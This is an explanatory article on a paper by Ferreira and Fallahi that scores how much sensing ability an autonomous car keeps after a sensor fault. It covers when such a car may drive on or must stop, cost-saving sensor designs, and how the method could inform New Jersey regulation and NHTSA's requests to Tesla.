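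Whether a car has enough sensors depends heavily on whether it must be able to drive on after one fails or only stop safely. In the paper's invented scores for measuring another vehicle's relative speed in fog, a camera gets 0.18, a lidar 0.33 and a radar 0.90. By the paper's formula, a car with one camera, two lidars and one radar facing forward has a joint score of 0.96. If the radar fails, the score falls to 0.63, or about 66% of the car's normal ability. The paper requires 70% for driving on and 50% for a safe stop, so this car may only make a safe stop.

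Ferreira and Fallahi applied the method to a model car with eight sensors and ten other components. At first the design failed in six cases because the car was supposed to keep driving after sensor faults. The worst case involved the same kind of task, measuring relative speed ahead in fog after the radars had failed. They then tried all 32 combinations of driving on or stopping after five kinds of sensor fault. The unchanged hardware passed under four combinations, all of which made the car stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

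The designers could simply remove only one component from the model car, the rear camera, and only under two of the four passing combinations. None of the 612 cases in which they removed two components passed. Merging the work of two similar sensors was more successful, and 130 of 192 cases passed. The cheapest design transferred half of the rear lidar's abilities to the front lidar and removed the rear one, which cut lifetime costs by 5.55%. It remained cheaper than the original under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions tested.

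The costs, like the scores, are synthetic, and the saving may be overestimated. The cheapest design relies on the car stopping after more kinds of fault, but the cost model leaves out towing, interrupted trips, idle taxis and the risk to passengers of stopping on a busy road.

The method could still make a law like New Jersey's clearer. The state could ask each company to show what its car can still detect after each sensor fault, in each kind of weather and at each speed for which the company wants permission. A slow shuttle on a sunny campus might then need less equipment than a motorway taxi. The company would have to support its scores with measurements, since it could otherwise pass by rating its sensors too generously. In its July letter, NHTSA already asked Tesla for some of these measurements, including the greatest distance at which its system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke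 and glare.
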